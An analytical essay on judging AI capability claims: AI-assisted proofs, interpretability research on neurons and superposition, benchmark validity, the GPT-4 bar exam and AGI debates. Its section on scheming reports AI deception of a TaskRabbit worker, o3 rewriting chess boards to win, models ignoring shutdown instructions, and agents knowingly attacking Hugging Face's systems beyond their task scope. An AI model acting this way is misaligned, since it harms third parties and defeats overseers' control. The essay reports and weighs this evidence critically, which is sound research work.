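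Many mathematicians dislike this. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can take responsibility for such a document or be fully certain that it is correct. De Toffoli and Duede say in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so they wouldn't call this one a proof. DeMillo and Lipton complain in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that OpenAI's hundreds of unread manuscripts will use up the attention mathematicians need to find what matters.

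The objection about certainty is weak, since nobody can be fully certain of a long human proof either, and referees miss errors that a checker would catch. The other objections are mainly about what mathematics is for. A theorem that nobody understands may well be worth less to mathematicians, and a pile of unread papers may be noise to the people who have to sort it. But a random string would not pass six proof checkers. Settling a famous problem that experts had failed to solve for 167 years is very strong evidence of mathematical capability, even though Alpöge's guidance means Claude can't take all the credit.

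The proof's enormous length adds nothing to that evidence, because it partly reflects a lack of editing. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and the true figure is about 60,000. Alpöge explained that he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway, so he had put no limit on the proof's length, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary.

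### A famous problem in five pages

Twelve days later, Anthropic published a solution to another famous problem, in a form that mathematicians can read. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space, as a rotation does. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis, so the axis is an *invariant subspace*. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a kind of space with lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. An internal Claude model built an operator that has no such subspace.

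The paper is five pages long, as Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) counts 3,753 lines of Lean. The code for the Riemann hypothesis is more than 4,000 times as long. The auditors confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which people found counterexamples in the 1980s. When they removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the claim false, the proof no longer passed. Anthropic's researchers had read and confirmed the argument before publication, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a step-by-step explanation of it.

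This result solves a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and its short argument makes it easier to see what the model did. Anyone who took unreadable output as a sign of capability would attribute it to a much weaker system than the one that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a readable argument can still be wrong. Two 2023 preprints by human mathematicians claimed to prove that every such operator does have an invariant subspace, and Claude's counterexample contradicts them.

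## Finding out what is unexplained and what an explanation changes

Mathematicians can check Claude's five-page counterexample without knowing how the model found it. But knowing its method would help a lot in predicting which problems it could solve next, because test results cover only the problems tested. "Nobody knows how it works" is too vague to help with such predictions. People know some things about a trained network exactly and others hardly at all, so an evaluator needs to find out which things are poorly understood.

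### Three levels of explanation

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any device that processes information: what task it performs, what procedure it follows, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. He called these the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels, and illustrated them with a cash register, whose task is addition. The register might add the way children learn at school, working from right to left and carrying digits, though a machine that stored numbers in another form would need a different procedure. Its parts might be gears or transistors.

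Researchers know the implementation level of a neural network completely. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* says, "We understand the math of the trained network exactly". Researchers also know a fair amount about the task, since they chose what to reward in training, although they can't be sure that the network learned to do only that. They don't know most of the procedure the network uses to do the task.

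The procedure is also the level that matters most for capability. Suppose two programs add whole numbers from 1 to 99. One looks up each answer in a stored table of 9,801 sums, and the other carries digits. Both get a perfect score on this task. Given 146 + 278, the first program has no answer in its table, while the second prints 424. An evaluator who knew the two procedures could predict this without testing either program on three-digit sums.

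### Whether experts understand neural networks

In November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked a university audience which groups of experts fully understand how systems like GPT and Claude work. He answered that no one does, because AIs are black boxes. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, agreed that nobody fully understands them but objected that the answer combined two claims. People who only exchange text with a model over the internet can't look inside it, but anyone who holds the weights can read its internal state layer by layer and hasn't finished making sense of it. Biologists are in a similar position with a worm whose 302 neurons they mapped in the 1980s and still argue about.

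Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject all talk of black boxes. They argue that engineers know how networks work, because they designed the structure and know what the networks are for and what function the networks have to approximate. On their account, people who call these systems mysterious are using the word "understanding" to sell AI "through mystification". They add that experts understand how pendulums and databases work, even though these also behave in ways nobody can predict or control.

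All the knowledge they list concerns the task or the implementation. People who say that nobody understands neural networks generally accept that knowledge, but mean that nobody can describe the procedure. To that extent, the two sides agree on the facts and disagree about how much someone has to know to count as understanding. A person who knows the rules of arithmetic and every transistor in a calculator could reasonably claim to understand it while not knowing which method it uses for square roots.

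Some of the disagreement is factual, though. Guest and colleagues also argue that networks can provide only correlations, that what remains unknown is the data stored inside them, and that someone who understands one unit understands thousands. A small example shows why understanding one unit isn't enough. Suppose a unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on when the sum exceeds a threshold, and we want it to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. It has to stay off when both inputs are off, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each input alone has to push the sum over the threshold, so both weights must be positive. But then the two inputs together also push the sum over the threshold, so the unit switches on when it should stay off, whatever its weights.

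Two layers of such units can do the task easily. Mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, so even when we know what each unit does, it takes research to find out which of an enormous number of possible procedures the whole network follows.

An evaluator can avoid the argument about the word by saying which level is unexplained. "We know the weights and the training task, but not how the model plans a proof" is true whichever way the word is used. It also makes clear that the gap is unfinished scientific work, so readers are unlikely to infer from it that the model is brilliant.

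### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Researchers looking for a network's procedure would ideally start by finding out what each of its neurons, the units in its inner layers, responds to. Early attempts were discouraging because a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a paper summary in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, neural networks seem to pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

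The usual explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons have only three pairs, no better than one concept per neuron, but 100 neurons have 4,950 pairs, and larger groups offer far more combinations. The drawback is interference. If a text mentions a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, just as they would for a cat and some bread. The scheme works as long as most concepts are absent from most texts, because such clashes are then rare.

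If networks work this way, a reader can learn very little from the activity of one neuron. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to translate the neurons' activity into a longer list of features, each meant to stand for one concept, but the translation lost a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that when one of the best autoencoders of the time was inserted into a language model, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

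### The dispute of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread it. He blamed the confusion in InceptionV1 on flaws in its design and on weak tools for studying it. The neuron for cats and cars, for instance, was responding to a V shape that both have. When he first studied the network, he found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. He later trained a version of the same size on the same data, with improvements other researchers had made to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

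Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, neurons in the smallest networks should have combined unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds.

Cammarata's claims about language models are more tentative. He estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction counts as a pole.) In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used a different model, different tools and a different standard, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress. He calls the essay a working hypothesis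 and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. The team set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, it would have risen by 0.058, and the model would typically have given the right token about 6% less probability.

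The team then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in plain English. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text. Random text is an easy comparison for a neuron that responds to, say, Colorado. That accuracy is also less useful when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires on one passage in 1,000, a model that is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires, will raise about 50 false alarms for every real case. A harder test gives better evidence. The team could use the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only summarized familiar examples would probably not have made this possible.

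Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for St John, the Gospel writer. It adds the word "John" both times, which connects two inputs that otherwise look unrelated. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, so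 the evidence doesn't come from Goodfire alone.

Several well-known researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. MIT Technology Review gathered their reactions, which *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

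Potts spoke before the November measurements, which make the claim about single neurons much more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, despite seeming contradictory, because they measure different things. Similarly, a reader can know what nearly every word in a foreign contract means without knowing what the contract commits them to. Cammarata says it is an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

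*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a later study by a pseudonymous group, shows how large the remaining problem may be. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each token (a fragment of text) to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect description of each neuron, a person would have to work out how 286,000 of them combined to produce one token. The Qwen model Goodfire had tested kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, once the group counted a set of always-on neurons that Goodfire had left untouched.

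Nanda's view fits a change his team had made a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more immediate uses. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved the same way. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to understand fully how models work, and that it now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

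The dispute over how much of a network people now understand includes cases that test the idea that opacity makes systems capable. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made language models easier to understand by forcing weights to zero, which also made models of a given size worse. Changes designed to make networks learn better also made InceptionV1 easier to understand. When Tigges and colleagues worked out what Qwen's neurons do, they didn't change the model's weights, so it could do exactly what it could before. If its earlier opacity had been a reason to think it highly capable, their findings would be a reason to think it less capable, which would be absurd.

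### Explanations that lower or narrow a claim

An explanation can still change what an evaluator should expect from a system on new cases. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, for example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had called one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky.

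The students next saw an explanation of each prediction. The researchers' method hides patches of a photograph in many combinations, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight. The patches with the most weight showed snow.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

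No comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change, but it doesn't easily explain why so many more students noticed the snow. The students had no reason to revise the eight right answers out of ten, but they had learned that the classifier would probably label the next wolf on grass a husky. The classifier was a toy even in 2016, so the experiment is evidence about how people use explanations, not about image recognition today.

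With language models, an explanation more often narrows a claim than overturns it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how several open models do short sums. They found that the models combine many simple rules rather than use a general method like carrying. Many neurons each recognised a pattern, such as a result in a certain range or an operand with a certain last digit, and raised the probability of the answers that fit. No single rule was enough, but several together supported the right answer. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum, the model made more errors than when they switched off the same number of others.

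A model like this can add, in that it usually gives the right answer to sums like those in the test. The explanation removes a reason to expect more. Someone who carries correctly can add numbers of any length, given enough paper, but a collection of rules for certain ranges may fail outside them. The finding also applies only to what a model does in one go. The AI systems of late 2026 can write out the steps or run a program, so they can still be good at arithmetic even if their mental arithmetic is poor. Their mental arithmetic also needs regular retesting because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

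Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law, under which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance. They trained the network further on examples of forces, had it predict others, and searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions. The formulas they found looked nothing like Newton's and differed between samples of solar systems.

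The network's forecasts of orbits were as accurate as before. Kepler, too, described the shape of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them with a force. But an evaluator who took the forecasts as a sign that the network had learned about gravity should now withdraw that claim, and shouldn't expect good predictions for a planet with two suns unless the network passes a test on such planets. The experiment isn't conclusive, because the network might contain something closer to Newton's law that the extra training failed to reveal. The result also doesn't generalize to every AI system. GPT-6 Astra's 49 right answers on TheoPhysEval are direct evidence of its ability in physics, and a small specialised network's failure doesn't weaken that evidence.

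### Explanations that support a claim or raise it

Sometimes the explanation shows that a system does have a general method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where the sum goes back to 0 after 112. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network first memorised those pairs, and much later it began to get the others right.

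The researchers worked out how from the weights. The network turns each number into an angle, as a clock face does. On an ordinary clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network adds the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the resulting angle, so a perfect match scores 1. If each number were just one step round the clock from the last, the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, almost a tie. So the network does the calculation with five different step sizes and adds up the scores, since only the right answer does well on all five.

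To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five rotations made the network much worse, while removing rotations it supposedly didn't use did not. They also found that the five rotations developed gradually during the long period when the network scored poorly on new pairs.

Knowing that the network rotates angles gives an evaluator good reason to expect right answers on pairs nobody has tried, and anyone who thought it had only memorised its examples should raise their opinion of it. This explanation also shows where the ability ends, since the network has no angle for the number 200. The explanation may not apply to other networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that fairly small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different procedure for the same task.

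People can even learn from a mechanism once they have found it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that separated the lines it chose from worse ones, and kept those that another network could learn from and that seemed rare in human games. Four grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and solved new positions. All four did better on the new positions.

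The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Still, the results suggest that some of the program's strength comes from ideas that very strong players can learn. Someone influenced by the AI effect might think less of AlphaZero once people could learn its ideas, even though it would beat them just as often as before.

Examining a model's internals can also show that a low score understates what the model can do. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, then test whether the knowledge is gone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied models trained to forget cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. If this is right, an evaluator who relied on the low score would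 underestimate the model, and someone else might later restore the knowledge.

### Using an explanation to choose tests

The best use of an explanation is to predict where a system will fail and then test it there. Anthropic's 2025 research on arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how this might work. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path that estimated the sum roughly and another that found its last digit. Suppose the rough estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct sum. With an estimate of 89, the nearest would be 85, and with 101 it would be 105, both wrong.

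So this procedure should produce answers that are exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, even on sums that involve no carrying. A program that sometimes forgot to carry from the units column would also be wrong by 10, but its wrong answers would always be too low and would occur only on sums that required that carry. An evaluator can collect the model's wrong answers to see which explanation fits, and can reject both if most of the errors are of some other size.

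Such a prediction can also make a score more informative. Suppose a model gets 3% of ordinary sums wrong, and an explanation suggests that the errors are concentrated in one identifiable tenth of the sums. The evaluator tests 200 sums from that tenth and finds 50 errors, then tests 200 of the other sums and finds one. The overall error rate is still about 3%, but a user who works mainly with the difficult sums should expect about 25%. If the error rates had been similar in both groups, the evaluator should have kept using the 3% figure and doubted the explanation.

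*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests asking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does. An evaluator could have one person forecast the model's results on 100 new questions using only the questions, and another do so using the explanation as well. If each gets 70 forecasts right, the explanation may be true, but it hasn't improved the forecasts. The questions should include unusual ones, because a model's behaviour is easiest to forecast on familiar text. The post recommends newly invented patterns, gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and the odd strings known to make models misbehave.

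### Explanations that are plausible but wrong

People readily accept an explanation that makes sense to them, and a model can supply one on request. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the units, carried the 1 and added the tens. Textbooks explain addition this way, but the researchers found that the model had used a different method. An evaluator who believed the reply would have expected the model to add numbers of any length.

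Researchers' own methods can mislead as well. In 2009, a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis mistakenly found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. If an analysis tests 10,000 spots and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem to respond by chance. Someone who searches a million neurons in an AI model for one that detects deception runs the same risk.

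*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability research has this problem on a large scale. Many of the field's common methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce convincing explanations of networks whose weights are random. Such a network can't do anything, so it has no ability that needs explaining. The paper recommends testing every explanation against definite alternatives and stating how uncertain the explanation is.

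The simplest comparison is with an untrained copy of the same network. Suppose a method finds a sensible description for 80% of the neurons in a trained model. If it also does so for 75% of the neurons in the untrained copy, the 80% is very weak evidence about what training produced. If the figure for the copy is 5%, the descriptions probably reflect something the model learned. Tigges and colleagues made a related comparison between neurons and random directions in the network.

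A correct explanation can also mislead if it is incomplete. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues examined mostly deals with Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. The description "this neuron detects Colorado" would be right nearly every time but would leave out the tornadoes. An evaluator who used it to rule out some behaviour would be making an assumption about activity that nobody had examined. The stakes are low for a single neuron, but someone might make the same mistake with a whole model by finding a sound procedure for ordinary requests and assuming that the model also follows it for unusual ones.

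## Wording a capability claim to fit the evidence

An assessor can test a system carefully, learn what they can about its mechanism, and still overclaim, which means stating more about the system's capability than the evidence supports. Underclaiming means stating less than the evidence supports. People often do either without writing anything plainly false.

### From a score to intelligence

Suppose a model correctly answers 85% of 1,000 school word problems. People might describe the result in any of these ways:

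| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "It got 85% of these questions right." | An accurate answer key and grader |
| "It can solve school word problems." | The same, plus new and reworded problems that represent the whole range |
| "It can reason mathematically." | The same, plus good results in other kinds of mathematics |
| "It is intelligent." | A definition of intelligence, and tests of everything the definition covers |

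Someone overclaims when they have the evidence for one row but write a sentence from a lower row. Nothing in the right-hand column is about explanations, so the lack of one doesn't justify a stronger claim. It can feel as though it does, because "nobody knows how it does this" seems to leave open the possibility that the system has a mind.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Sometimes a test's label already contains the overclaim. A program scores GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, by checking whether each final answer matches the key. Yet Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that its stated subject is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Whether the score reflects that ability is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

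In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) think that researchers have treated some benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a method of scoring) as if they covered everything. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a children's book about Grover, a Sesame Street character. The museum supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. It has a Carrot Room and a room for things you find on a wall, and the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. One of the creators of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, similarly called it an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". But every benchmark is finite, and its makers often choose whatever tasks are easy to collect.

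School exams, like AI benchmarks, are finite and somewhat arbitrary, but employers still learn something from them because they have long experience of how people with good marks perform at work. An AI system with the same marks may have quite different strengths and weaknesses, so someone has to gather that experience again for AI.

Most benchmark developers have given readers little help with this. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024:

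- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately well. Still, readers of a typical benchmark article could not tell whether a small gap between two models was due to chance. Bean and colleagues also give an example of how a sound exam can mislead. The AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

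Psychologists check whether a new test's results agree closely with those of tests of the same ability, and less closely with those of tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked models about as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did. So a model that rises to the top of a reasoning test may have improved at everything, not just reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. Developers often report only this measure of bias, so a model that had become better at reasoning could look less biased.

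One might take agreement between tests as evidence of general intelligence. In psychology, that term describes the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in 19 language models. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% for typical sets of human tests.

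Krakauer points out that newer models do better on everything, which is enough to produce correlations between benchmark scores. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Developers also train models on similar text and try to improve the same well-known scores. The correlations therefore don't show that a single ability produces all the scores, but an assessor can still use them to predict that a model with a high score on one of these benchmarks will probably do well on the others.

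### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted the reported score of 298 out of 400 for the sake of argument and asked which test takers OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with.

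The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. The figure of 90% seems to have come from an Illinois chart for a February exam, and most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Martínez estimated where GPT-4 would rank in other groups. Each figure is the percentage of the group that scored lower:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
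| July test takers in Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45–48 | 69 | 15 |

(Martínez gives both 45 and 48 for the whole exam among people who passed.)

Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam, defended the 90th-percentile figure. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that it was conservative because they had thrown out some high essay scores and compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which may have set later students back. Their draft focused on the score and mentioned the percentile only in a footnote.

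The discarded essay scores and the pandemic are reasons to think that GPT-4 might deserve a higher score or face weaker competition in a later year. Neither addresses the objection that many people in the February group have already failed. The percentile was poorly supported, but GPT-4's score was enough to pass, and Martínez called it an impressive leap over the previous model's. The claim "GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, enough to pass" would have avoided most of the dispute.

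Even a correct percentile wouldn't show that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. Martínez notes that the exam covers general principles, not any particular state's law, and that practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. People also sit the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 could in effect draw on the enormous amount of text it had learned from.

Later models have done better on law exams. Professors at the University of Maryland graded AI answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo would have earned grades from B+ to D, while OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s in spring 2025, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). A year later, GPT-5.5 earned grades from A+ to B+, which the professors described as no noticeable improvement on o3.

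TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) quotes the professors as saying that the apparent plateau in exam performance may reflect a wider one, or just noise in a small sample. Eight grades are too few to tell which, and the exams can't measure improvement beyond an A+, the highest grade available. Concluding from them that AI had stopped getting better at law would be underclaiming.

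### "Sparks" of general intelligence

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, made a much broader claim about GPT-4. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. The team gave GPT-4 dozens of varied challenges. In one, GPT-4 wrote code that drew a unicorn. After the researchers altered the code and removed the horn, GPT-4 put the horn back in the right place. Bubeck told Eisenstein, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, that this was "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening".

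In the unicorn test, GPT-4 had to work out which shape in the altered code was the head, so it couldn't succeed just by repeating a drawing from its training data. But one success doesn't show how often the model succeeds. A stronger test would use 50 drawings, each with a different part missing, and count the correct repairs.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told Eisenstein that the experiments weren't reproducible because outsiders didn't know which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. Marcus, in *The Sparks of AGI?*, objected that nobody could test the central claim without access to the training data. He also asked whether a calculator might count as an early, incomplete AGI. If it might, readers could learn almost nothing about GPT-4 from that label.

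Bubeck's team reported GPT-4's successes but also its failures, such as Sudoku puzzles it couldn't solve. Some critics overstated the opposite case. In August 2023 the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas called GPT-4 "utterly incapable of reasoning" after it did badly on 21 problems. Its mix of successes and failures is evidence against both that claim and the claim that it can reason about anything.

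Another argument for AGI is that researchers have found patterns inside the models that correspond to things in the world. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) showed that much simpler methods, including ones that combine the data at random, also produce patterns that predict outside facts. Nobody had called those methods intelligent, so such patterns are not evidence of AGI.

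The dispute over the term "AGI" has continued since GPT-4. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra could qualify as AGI (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). Mitchell was still arguing that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition (Quanta Magazine, 2026, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*). Whether Brockman is right depends on how AGI is defined. Astra's score on the physics problems in TheoPhysEval is more useful to a physicist deciding whether to use the model, and it doesn't depend on that definition.

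### AI scheming and the apes that learned signs

Claims about what a system is inclined to do need the same care. An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute and took the risk seriously, but thought the evidence was too weak for confident claims in either direction.

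Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such stories without counting how often the apes combined signs in ways that made no sense. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded all the exchanges between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and the recordings showed that his trainers had been unconsciously prompting him, much as Clever Hans's questioners had prompted the horse.

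Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to them to get past a test meant to block computer programs. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the web on the model's behalf. In a chess study, researchers reported that models often cheated by hacking the game, but they counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Anyone who took Deep Blue's 44th move for strategy made the same mistake. The chess researchers also had much better evidence, since OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

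Other studies lacked a control condition. If a model is told to achieve a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, it may sometimes ignore the second instruction. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario, such as two contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If the model ignores the second instruction equally often there, the shutdown result comes from the contradiction and is little evidence of a wish to survive.

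There are good replies to some of this criticism. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a model *can* deceive someone, and one study of deception presents its finding as no more than that. Showing that the model usually deceives people would still require a high rate of deception. Others argue that the stakes are too high to wait for perfect evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the importance of a danger shouldn't change anyone's assessment of the evidence for it. The two positions are compatible, since a company can take precautions against a danger that has a 5% chance of being real without announcing that it is real.

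Stronger evidence of misbehaviour came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. VandeHei and Allen quote the reasoning of one agent, which noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing it. Unlike a role-play, the attack had a real victim. The incident supports the claim that these agents sometimes knowingly exceed their instructions to finish a task. By itself, it doesn't show that they have long-term goals of their own, or how often agents would do the same in ordinary work.

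### Who gains from mystery

Some overclaims are honest mistakes, but companies also have a commercial reason to make their systems sound mysterious. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) argues that talk of black boxes makes AI seem "more mysterious, even sublime", and that this helps to sell it. A company's inability to fully control its product is a problem, but it becomes a selling point if customers take it as a sign of intelligence.

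In 2020, Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford described a related pattern, "enchanted determinism", in which people speak of deep learning as magical and beyond explanation, yet trust it to make accurate predictions. Campolo and Crawford argued that this protects the people who build and use such systems from responsibility for what the systems do. Guest and colleagues make a similar charge of mystification.

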